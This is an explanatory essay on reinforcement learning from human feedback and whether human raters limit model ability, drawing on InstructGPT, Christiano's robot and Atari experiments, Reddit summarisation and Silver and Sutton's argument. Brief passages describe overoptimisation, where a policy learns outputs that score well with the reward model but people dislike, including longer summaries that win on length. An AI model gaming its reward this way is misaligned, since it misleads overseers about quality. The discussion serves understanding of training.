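# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Is the Model Limited by Its Human Raters?

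## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People supply the standard, which raises the question of whether the model can become better than the people who judge it. A further question is what changes when the reward comes from a game result, a test suite or a proof checker instead of from people.

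The answers depend on the details of the procedure, especially which parts people do. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. OpenAI then used the same methods, with small changes, for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for each stage. Current models are far more capable and their training has many more stages, but the basic steps are still recognisable.

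### Demonstrations and comparisons

The procedure starts from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continues with the name George W. Bush, then moves off topic to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the Llama model further, gives the name and the dates in two sentences and stops.

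People first write examples of good responses to prompts. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors for this work, and the resulting training set covered about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 then trained on these demonstrations by the same next-token prediction as before, so at this stage it was imitating people.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a rater ranks them. A rater is a person who compares or scores a model's outputs for training. ("Supervisor" is the broader term, and includes a model that does this job.) Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political offices change hands. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa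 answer. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response to imitate.

Comparisons are also easy to collect in large numbers. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this stage produced at least about 200,000 pairs. But the data are noisy. Two raters agreed only about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one rater each, so no second rater could correct mistakes.

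### The reward model

A reward model is a model that learns from these comparisons to predict which output raters would prefer, and then scores new outputs. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns one number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

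If outputs A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that raters will prefer A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the approach to modern neural networks, compares the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate one player's chance of beating the other.

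Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair of outputs, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores the chosen output 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen output 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction.

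The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero at the average score of the raters' own demonstrations. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates an output above the typical human-written example. The formula allows such scores, but a high score is only a prediction of what raters would prefer and may be wrong.

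The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that raters stop making mistakes when one output is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the case, so they added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With that change, the model predicts that raters will choose the better option 84% of the time instead of 88% when the reward difference is 2, and no more than 95% of the time however large the difference.

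On outputs of the kind they were trained on, the reward models tested by Ouyang and colleagues predicted a rater's choice roughly as well as a second rater would have. The researchers split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of those raters with 72.4% accuracy and the preferences of the group left out with 69.6%, while raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

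### Training against the reward model

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is now called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. In InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

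A policy that trains freely against an imperfect score may come to produce outputs that score well and that people dislike, a failure known as overoptimisation. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, wrote the full reward as

R = r − β log(π/π_ref)

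Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current policy gives to the output, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model, the model before reinforcement learning, gives to the same output. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For example, an output with r = 2 and a log ratio of 5 is about 148 times as probable as it was at the start. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the full reward is 1.5. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 and the full reward is −0.5, which is lower than the full reward of 0 for an output with a score of 0 and an unchanged probability.

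The average of the log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalising it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

Liu and colleagues give an exact expression for the policy that would maximise this objective. Each output's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If one output scores 2 points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7.4 when β = 1, and by a factor in the hundreds of millions when β = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the expression shows that RLHF reweights outputs the starting model could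 already produce. This is not a strict limit, because a language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability. But training has to sample an output before it can reinforce it, and in practice it will never sample most of them.

### What the people do, and what they do not

People do three separate jobs in this procedure. They write demonstrations of how to do a task, judge outputs by ranking them, and write down what counts as good. It is easy to confuse these jobs when arguing about human limits. At OpenAI, contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs, while researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

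Demonstrating a behaviour, judging it and choosing the criterion for judging it require different abilities. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it. Even a careful rater can apply a poor criterion. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their raters to reward epistemic humility, the admission of uncertainty where it exists, and the trained model sometimes hedged excessively. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction was partly responsible, but did not test this. They also changed the criterion between training and evaluation, with raters prioritising helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the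 final evaluations.

Raters see only a tiny share of what the reward model scores. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model was meant to reduce the need for human feedback, because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people could watch. InstructGPT's raters mostly compared outputs from the model trained on demonstrations, and only occasionally outputs from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. So the reward model has to extrapolate from an earlier model's outputs to those of the model as reinforcement learning changes it.

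Most of the model's competence comes from pretraining, not from the raters. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one such unit is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model on demonstrations took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. Together, these two stages used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Computation is not the same as skill, though, and a stage that uses little of it could still teach a great deal. The model's performance on tasks with few training examples is better evidence. More than 96% of the InstructGPT dataset was in English, and code was rare in it, yet the trained model could write a story in French on request and explain what a piece of code was for. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with selected examples and did not measure it. They also found that GPT-3 could do the same tasks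 if the user prompted it carefully, which suggests that the ability was there before any rater saw an output.

Lambert calls this the elicitation view, in which training after pretraining draws out abilities that the pretrained model already has. One of his examples is OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the later training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But he now expects the view to hold only where the later training is fairly light. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, used 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining, or about 5%, and the share has been growing since. In 2026, a single experimental run in research on scaling up reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. It is fair to say that InstructGPT's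 raters steered abilities they had not created, but that is harder to assume for a model trained for months on problems with checkable answers.

### Rewards without a judge

An automated reward is one that a program computes without a person, or a model of a person, judging the output. For example, if the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a program can run the function on a hundred prepared lists and return 1 if every list comes out in order and 0 otherwise. People still decide what counts as good, because they choose the task and write the test. But no one has to read the code, and the reward does not depend on whether anyone could have written it or would have liked it. Training language models with rewards from such checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

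### The method in 2026

In the September 2026 edition, Lambert describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the series of steps that follows pretraining. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, with a smaller gain in capability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises performance in areas such as mathematics and programming, and is where most of the recent innovation has happened. Liu and colleagues treat both verifiable rewards and feedback from AI models instead of people as extensions of RLHF.

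Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, uses the exact expression for the best policy to rewrite the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons. This makes training much simpler, but the training signal still comes from the raters' choices.

The developers of several large models of 2026 use a more elaborate process. They first train specialist models, each with its own examples and extensive reinforcement learning in one field. They then merge the specialists by training a single final model to reproduce what they do, using text that the final model has written. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 has nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra have more than ten each. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before the merging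 step.

Writing demonstrations is the human task that has changed most since InstructGPT. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, a set of 10,000 human-written examples was as good as anything available for instruction tuning. Large sets of examples written by other models now work better on most tasks. Tülu 3, from late 2024, was trained on about a million mostly synthetic examples, then on about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 problems with verifiable rewards. It is hard for outsiders to know how much human judgement still goes into ChatGPT or Claude, because their developers have not published their full training methods.

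## What it would mean for the rater to be the limit

The claim that RLHF limits a model to "human level" can mean several things, because people differ widely in ability and the same person may be good at one part of a task and poor at another. Some versions of the claim are easy to refute, and one is true but still allows a model to be far better than any person. The version most worth arguing about is about what raters can recognise.

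### Which level, and whose

A rater's "level" can mean how well they do a task or how well they judge someone else's attempt at it. Many readers who couldn't write a good novel can recognize one, and someone who takes an hour to solve a sudoku can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes. In RLHF, the demonstrations depend on how well raters do the task, while the reward depends on how well they judge attempts at it.

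A limit set by the rater moves when the developer hires different people or gives them better tools. InstructGPT's reward model learned from many people's comparisons, so its scores did not reflect any one person's ability. A panel that discusses a hard case may catch a mistake that most of its members missed. Raters with a search engine can catch a wrong date they would otherwise have missed. A club chess player who has a chess engine and trusts it can judge moves about as well as the engine.

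Even in chess alone, human level covers a wide range. Under the Elo formula, a club player rated 1,600 can expect to score about one point in a thousand games against an opponent rated 2,800, roughly the level of the world's best players. A model could therefore play far better than the people who rated it and still lose to an expert. Some people set the limit higher still, at everything humanity knows, which is far more than any rater knows.

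Whether a model has surpassed its raters also depends on whether we measure approval, which is how often raters prefer an output, or truth, which is whether the answer is correct or the design works. Raters can prefer a confident wrong answer. A model can surpass its raters in approval fairly easily, since it only has to write things they like better than their own writing, but that would not show that its answers are more accurate than theirs.

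### Three different claims

The demonstration limit is the claim that a model cannot do a task better than its supervisor can. The judgement limit is the claim that a model cannot improve in ways its supervisor cannot recognise. Both are much stronger than the claim that some error always remains because the human signal is imperfect.

To make the differences exact, let q(x) be the real quality of an output x, and s(x) the score the supervisor would give it. Let d be the quality of the supervisor's own best work, and m the quality of the trained model's output.

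- Demonstration limit: m ≤ d.
- Judgement limit: if y is really better than x, so that q(y) > q(x), but s(y) ≤ s(x), then training on s will not move the model from x to y.
- Remaining error: m is lower than the highest possible q.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100. A supervisor's own best work scores 60, but she ranks outputs correctly up to 85 and cannot tell apart anything above that. Training on her judgements can bring the model to 85, 25 points above her own best work, so the demonstration limit is false in this case. The judgement limit is true, because she gives the same score to outputs at 88 and 97, and her comparisons therefore don't move the model from one to the other. This leaves an error of 15 points, the distance from 85 to 100.

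The model might still end up above 85. If she chooses randomly between very good outputs, her choices don't push the model up or down, and a pretrained model that already produced some outputs worth 97 would keep producing them. But if she marked down everything above 85 because it looked strange to her, training would remove the best outputs.

A model can be far above human level even if some of its error never goes away. Suppose mistakes in the training labels cause a model to misread 1 X-ray in 100, however long it trains, while the best radiologist misreads 5 in 100. People's mistakes permanently limit the model, but it still makes a fifth as many errors as the best radiologist. So a proof that errors shared by all raters leave a permanent gap would not show that the model stays at human level.

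### When a person's judgement settles the matter

If an audience laughs at a joke, the joke is funny to that audience, and the audience can't be wrong about that. The judgement limit holds for such tasks but does no harm, because a joke the audience could never find funny would not be a better joke for them. A model could still become funnier than any comedian, and the audience would be able to recognise the improvement.

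Whether a bridge design holds depends on the steel, the load and the wind. An engineer's approval is evidence that the bridge will hold, often very good evidence, but an approved bridge can still fall down. For tasks like this, the judgement limit could stop a model from learning designs that are actually better.

Many tasks combine the two. A patient is the authority on whether a doctor's letter is clear and kind, but the right dose does not depend on what the patient thinks. A rater who compares two such letters usually gives one overall verdict, so the rater may prefer the kinder letter even if it gives the wrong dose.

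Even in matters of taste, the rater is often not the person whose taste counts. A middle-aged contractor who rates a joke meant for teenagers has to predict whether they would laugh. He can be wrong about that, just as the engineer can be wrong about the bridge.

### A chess move before and after the game

Suppose a model learning chess gives up a rook for a bishop. The trade loses material immediately but creates pressure that gives the model an advantage twenty moves later. From this position, the sacrifice wins 60% of games and a safe alternative wins 50%, with no draws. A club player who compares the two moves on the board prefers the safe one 80% of the time.

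Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the safe move. If the model initially chose the two moves equally often, the best policy plays the sacrifice about 6% of the time with a penalty of β = 0.5, and less than once in a million times with β = 0.1. Adding more club players of the same standard would not help, because they would have the same preference.

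Now suppose the same player rates the games after they have ended. He compares one that included the sacrifice with one that included the safe move, and prefers whichever the model won. Half of these pairs are ties, because the model won both games or lost both. In the rest, he prefers the game with the sacrifice 60% of the time. The reward gap is now 0.41 in favour of the sacrifice, whose share rises from 50% to 69% with β = 0.5, and to 98% with β = 0.1.

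The player's understanding of chess has not improved. He may still think the sacrifice was a blunder that happened to work. He could not have played it or recognised it as good, but after the game he only needs to know who won, and a program could also have given the model that result.

An early judgement of a move takes a few seconds, while comparing two moves by their results takes roughly 200 games with each before a difference of ten percentage points stands out clearly from luck. A result also depends on every move in the game, so a good sacrifice gets a bad mark whenever the model blunders later. This is manageable in chess because a computer can play a great many games, but it would be a serious obstacle for a model that designs bridges.

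Whether the rater can follow the reason for a move matters as well as when he judges it. Suppose instead that the model gives up its queen to force checkmate in three moves. The club player might never have found the idea, but once he sees it he can check that every reply loses. The model has then done better than its rater could, and he has rewarded it correctly in the middle of the game. He limits the model when the reason for a move lies too far ahead or is too complicated for him to follow.

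Raters can also judge at points between "before" and "after". The club player could judge the rook sacrifice ten moves later, when the pressure on the other side is easier to see. Even after a bridge has carried its first lorry, the outcome is only partly known, because the bridge may still fail decades later.

### Silver and Sutton's argument

David Silver and Richard Sutton base their case against human ratings on this difference in timing. Fortune (2026) credits Silver with an instrumental role in AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, and Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter for an MIT Press book, they call the usual way of rewarding language models "human prejudgement" (Silver and Sutton, 2025). An expert judges an action, or chooses among several, without seeing what it leads to. Their examples of such actions are a health assistant's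 advice, a tutoring program's teaching and an experiment proposed by a scientific agent.

Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The reward is a person's judgement of an action, made before anyone knows the consequences.
2. Training drives the policy towards whatever that judgement ranks highest.
3. People undervalue some good strategies because they do not understand them.
4. So the policy never learns those strategies.

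The conclusion is a form of the judgement limit. Silver and Sutton call it an "impenetrable ceiling", but they write that prejudgement only "usually" leads to it. They leave the step about how training works mostly implicit.

The premise that raters judge outputs before seeing their consequences fits ordinary RLHF fairly well. A rater who prefers one piece of medical advice to another has not followed either to see what happens. But some outputs, such as jokes, have their main effect while the rater is reading them, and a rater who runs code before scoring it has seen at least some of its consequences.

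Silver and Sutton also write that RLHF gives human experts the job that a value function did in older reinforcement learning systems. A value function is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. In a chess program, it estimates the chance of winning from a given position, and training corrects the estimate as games finish. The club player in the chess example also estimates how the game will go, but if training uses only his estimate, the game's result never corrects it.

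Training only approximately drives the policy to whatever people rank highest. It follows the reward model's predictions, which may differ from what people would say, and the KL penalty stops the policy before it reaches the top of the ranking. At β = 0.5, the chess model still played the sacrifice 6% of the time. It could still find the move, and a different reward could bring the move back. The rater limited how often the model used an ability it already had. The problem is greater for a strategy the model has never tried, because a rater who would reject it on sight gives the model no reward for starting to explore it.

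The argument only works if raters undervalue an unfamiliar strategy enough to rank it below the best familiar one. Suppose the unfamiliar strategy is worth 10 and the familiar one is worth 5. If raters give the unfamiliar strategy 7, it still ranks first and the policy still learns it, so they would have to score it below 5. Raters also have to share this error, since individual errors in both directions tend to cancel out. And people sometimes overrate what they don't understand, as when they are impressed by jargon.

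Silver and Sutton offer no experiment on how often raters reject better strategies. Their closest evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which discovered strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play both games. This shows that strong players had failed to find good strategies, but not that they would have rejected them if shown them. A grandmaster who never thought of a move might still have preferred it in a side-by-side comparison, and in that case the rater would not have been the limit.

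Elsewhere in the essay, they claim more broadly that reinforcement learning centred on human judgement stops agents from going beyond existing human knowledge. This does not follow from the argument about raters. If a model proves a new theorem and a mathematician checks the proof and approves it, she has rewarded something that nobody knew before. Her judgement limits the model to proofs she can follow, and there are many more of those than proofs anyone has already found.

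They also argue from imitation. A model trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. One trained on material from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their minds. The argument applies to raters as well as to training text, since physicists of 1726 would probably have marked down a correct account of quantum mechanics. They might have judged it differently if they had judged it after the consequences, once they had seen its predictions come true.

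### Human feedback that they accept

Silver and Sutton leave a role for people in training. They call a reward "grounded" when it comes from the environment, which for them includes people. A user could report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they felt after exercise or how much a headache hurt. Silver and Sutton expect such reports to lead to better help than an expert who judges the recipe, the exercise programme or the treatment in advance. These reports are human feedback, and a reward model could learn from them in the same way as it learns from comparisons, but they come from people who have experienced the result.

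A person's report after the event is not always enough to judge the outcome. People are the authority on whether they enjoyed a cake or whether their head hurts, but not on whether their headache tablets are damaging their kidneys. To learn that, the assistant needs a blood test or several more years of reports.

People would also keep control of the goal. In one of Silver and Sutton's designs, a user asks to become fitter, and a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Most of the learning comes from the measurements, and a small amount of human feedback steers it. The final judgement is still a person's, but that person has lived with the results. The judgement limit could return in a narrower form, for harms that the user never notices or never connects with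 the assistant.

Their list of possible grounded signals includes costs, energy consumption, profit, exam results and likes. Some of these still involve prejudgement. An exam mark can depend on what an examiner thinks a good answer looks like, and someone who likes a post about a diet has read the post but may not have tried the diet. So a signal described as grounded may still come too early to reflect the results. Measurements that involve no person have other problems.

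### Silver's company

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to build AI that learns by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers large language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. He says the company aims for an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

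In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Three of its six new "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for the investor Sequoia, Huang and Lin say the system will have no pretraining and will discover all knowledge through its own experience. *The Superlearner*, from Index Ventures, another investor, gives the company's thesis that human knowledge is itself the ceiling on intelligence. Sutton has taken a similar direction with Oak Lab, which Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes as building agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people.

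Silver's position in 2026 is broader than a claim about raters. A language model whose reinforcement learning uses only problems with checkable answers has no rater, but it first learned from human text, so his objection to relying on human knowledge would still apply. If Ineffable Intelligence succeeds without pretraining, it will show that a system can do without human data, but not whether raters were holding back the models trained with RLHF. The size of the investment is evidence of confidence in Silver and his plan, but it doesn't test the argument either.

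### The case for recognition

The opposing view is that people can recognise better work than they can produce, and Christiano and colleagues designed their method around this ability. The model does the difficult work of finding a good output, and the rater only has to choose it when it appears.

A writer might produce a brilliant opening sentence only once in a hundred attempts but always recognize one. If a model no better than she is writes a hundred openings, there is a 63% chance that at least one is brilliant. She picks it out, and training makes sentences like it more common. If the model eventually writes a brilliant opening most of the time, it has become far better at openings than she is, although she has never approved anything beyond her own best work.

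Improvements can also build on one another. Suppose a model starts at the level of the 1,600-rated club player, and each round of training produces a version that beats the previous one in 60% of games, a gain of about 70 Elo points. After twenty rounds the model would be rated about 3,000, higher than any human player. A rater would only have had to prefer the slightly better play each time, without ever having to imagine chess at that level.

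This reasoning is weakest in assuming that raters keep choosing correctly as the play improves. A person who can see the difference between play rated 1,600 and 1,670 may see none between 2,600 and 2,670. Some improvements also don't come in small, visible steps. Silver and Sutton note that an action may bring no benefit, or even do harm, in the short term and still contribute to long-term success. The rook sacrifice is an example, because the model has to pass through a position that looks worse to the rater before it reaches one that looks better.

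The two sides can therefore agree about the mate in three and about the finished game. They disagree about how much valuable work resembles the rook sacrifice, and the amount probably differs by field. A mathematician can check a long proof line by line. The benefits of a treatment for a chronic disease may take ten years to appear, so a doctor comparing two treatment plans today has to guess which is better.

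## Judging work one could not produce

A model that only imitates is largely limited by the skill of the people it copies. A model that copies a chess player's moves perfectly will play as well as that player, and its training never rewards it for playing better. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) went further in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, calling it impossible for an imitator to significantly exceed human performance.

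In training on comparisons, the rater only ranks the policy's attempts. The best attempt in a batch may be better than anything she could have made, and if she ranks it first, training makes the policy more likely to produce similar attempts.

### The best of sixteen drafts

Suppose a model's drafts are on average only as good as the rater's own writing, with the same spread from bad to good. The model writes 16 drafts, and the rater, who can rank them perfectly, picks the best. If a random piece of her own writing is added, each of the 17 pieces is equally likely to be the best, so hers comes top 1 time in 17. The draft she picked therefore beats a random piece of her own work 16 times in 17, which puts it on average at about the 94th percentile of what she can write.

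She can gain from choosing among drafts even if her judgement is imperfect. If she can only separate the better eight drafts from the worse eight, and picks one of the better eight at random, her pick averages about the 74th percentile. She can also gain when the model's drafts are worse than hers on average. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and the model's average draft is one standard deviation below her average, at her 16th percentile. The best of 16 such drafts still beats a random piece of her own about three times in four.

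Each additional draft helps less than the one before. The best of 100 drafts averages the 99th percentile of the model's output, and the best of 1,000 averages the 99.9th. A poor writer's 99.9th percentile may still be worse than a good novelist's ordinary page, so one round of picking brings limited improvement. Training can bring more because it changes the drafts themselves. Once the policy usually writes as well as the earlier picks, the best of the next 16 drafts can be better than those picks.

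As a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues sampled many summaries of a post and kept the one their reward model scored highest. The KL divergence of this method from the starting model is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N for N samples, or about 1.8 when N is 16. Their final policies, trained with reinforcement learning, had divergences of 14 and 18. These figures can't be converted directly into an equivalent number of samples, because reinforcement learning moved the policy further than selection did for the same average reward. But they show that training moved the policy much further from the starting model than picking the best of 16 would have.

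### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tried the method with contractors who knew nothing about the simulated robots or the training algorithm. A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which "better things happen". She could also say that the clips were equally good or that she couldn't tell. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. Before rating an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because the researchers had found that short clips often made no sense to someone who had never played.

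This was enough for most of the robot tasks. With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on eight tasks as agents trained on the real reward, a formula based on quantities such as speed and position. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors' choices worked better than choices computed from the formula. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to help. The method was also cheap. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, against roughly $25 for the computing.

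The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. Christiano and colleagues trained it to flip, land upright and repeat the movement. They gave the feedback themselves instead of using contractors, and needed only 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. A person would find it very hard to demonstrate the backflip by controlling the robot's joints, and the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward formula for it, but anyone can see whether the robot has landed on its foot or its head. They used 800 comparisons to train another robot to run on one leg.

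The backflip is good evidence against the demonstration limit, although the evidence is a video and nobody measured how well a person would have done at the controls. It is also a favourable case, because the raters could see everything that mattered within two seconds and knew exactly what they wanted.

Two of the Atari games show how much depends on what raters can see. In Enduro, a racing game, the player scores by passing other cars. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random hardly ever passes one, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent was making some progress towards passing. The agent trained on their choices scored higher than one trained on the game's own reward with a standard algorithm, A3C. An older algorithm, DQN, did about as well as the human-trained agent when it used the game's reward, so the comparison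 with A3C does not show that the contractors' feedback was better than the reward itself. Still, this complicates Silver and Sutton's case against judging early. When success is rare, a person who sees that an attempt is going in the right direction can supply information that the final result does not yet contain.

In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of the blocks it lands on. The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, while an agent trained on comparisons computed from the score eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short Qbert clips were confusing and hard to evaluate. Later experiments by Ibarz and colleagues fit this explanation. Their contractors' choices did not reflect small differences within a clip, such as whether the character had covered one block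 or two, but the reward model trained on those choices matched the true score well over stretches of 1,000 steps.

Christiano and colleagues could afford only one run per task with human feedback, compared with three to five for the other methods, so one careless contractor could noticeably change a result. On the Hopper task, progress was irregular because one contractor did not follow the usual labelling schedule.

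### Beating the demonstrator

None of this shows how the agents compared with the contractors, because nobody recorded the contractors' scores. Ibarz and colleagues could make a better comparison, between an agent's score and that of the expert who had demonstrated the game. In each of nine Atari games, they first trained the agent to imitate the expert's play, then trained it further on comparisons of short clips.

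The agents beat the demonstrator in two of the nine games, Pong and Enduro. These results show that an agent can learn from comparisons of its own attempts and outplay the person it first copied, but they come with large qualifications. Most of the comparisons came from a program that picked whichever clip had earned more points, and agents trained on human contractors' comparisons were clearly worse in Pong. In Enduro the agents beat the demonstrator under every training condition, but Ibarz and colleagues describe this demonstrator as relatively poor. Contractors rated the clips and experts gave the demonstrations, so no one compared an agent with its own rater.

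Not all seven failures are evidence of a limit in the rater. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all. Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress from comparisons, because a rater cannot favor progress toward a score if the agent never reaches the key.

A learned reward can reintroduce the limits of demonstration, as it did in Breakout. To save labelling time, Ibarz and colleagues had a program mark the demonstrator's clips as better than clips of the agent's early play. This helped in several games where rewards were hard to find, but it hurt in Breakout because the demonstrator had never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall of blocks. A rater watching the clips could have preferred a tunnel when one appeared, whereas the program always ranked the demonstrator's play higher.

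### Summaries of Reddit posts

Summarization is a harder test, because a good summary is harder to recognize than a good backflip. Many people who write long posts on Reddit add a one- or two-line summary at the end. Stiennon and colleagues trained some models to imitate these summaries, and trained others further on raters' comparisons of summaries. Raters then compared the models' summaries with those the posters had written.

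Raters preferred the imitating model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time. For a model trained on human comparisons of summaries, the figure was 61%, even though that model had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), a tenth as many as the imitating model.

Some of the gain came from length. The models had learned to write longer summaries, which fit in more of the post. When the researchers adjusted for this, a larger model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of the time, about five percentage points less than before. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model full marks for 45% of its summaries, against 23% for the posters'. (These are results for moderate training. When the researchers trained much harder against a reward model, raters liked the summaries less.)

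But the posters and the raters were different people. Posters who add a summary line to their own posts are probably not trying very hard, and have no instructions about what to include. The raters had detailed instructions, practice and regular feedback from the researchers, so they might have written much better summaries. Stiennon and colleagues considered paying them to write enough summaries to train a model for comparison, but found it too expensive. The experiment therefore shows that the model surpassed the posters, whose summaries it first imitated, but leaves open whether it surpassed the raters.

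The researchers' work with news articles is a reason to be careful about human-written baselines. Raters preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written highlights that served as its reference summary. The researchers examined 143 comparisons and found 20 in which raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of these, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The highlights were often meant for readers who had already seen the headline, so a model that beat them would often have beaten text written for a different purpose.

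### Who decides that the model won

The 61% win rate measures approval by raters from the same group as those whose choices trained the model. If all the raters like a confident tone, training teaches the model to sound confident, and the raters then count that confidence as quality in the evaluation.

On one set of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the raters had unusual preferences, but raters and researchers could still share a weakness. Agreement was lower on harder choices and could fall to about 65% for two summaries from the same trained model, not far above the 50% expected by chance. When researchers discussed a comparison with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may help people notice things they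 had missed, but they may also just persuade each other to agree.

An independent measure would depend on something other than whether a reader likes the summary. The researchers defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to a person who reads only the summary. A direct test would be to write ten questions about each post, give the summary to people who have never seen the post, and count how many questions they answer correctly. The raters did something slightly similar when they wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed afterwards, but the raters still gave the final verdict themselves.

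Atari games already have an independent measure, the game score. That makes the Atari results better evidence about real performance than the summary results, even though summarising is closer to what people now use language models for. But the score is only useful if it measures what the raters were trying to reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, human raters marked the agent down when its character died, but the game does not subtract points for dying. An agent that gave up points to avoid dying would score lower while doing what the raters wanted.

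Another way to compare judges with authors is to ask the judges to improve the model's work. When Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to make small edits to summaries, a second group of people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. So the raters could still find and fix faults in those summaries.
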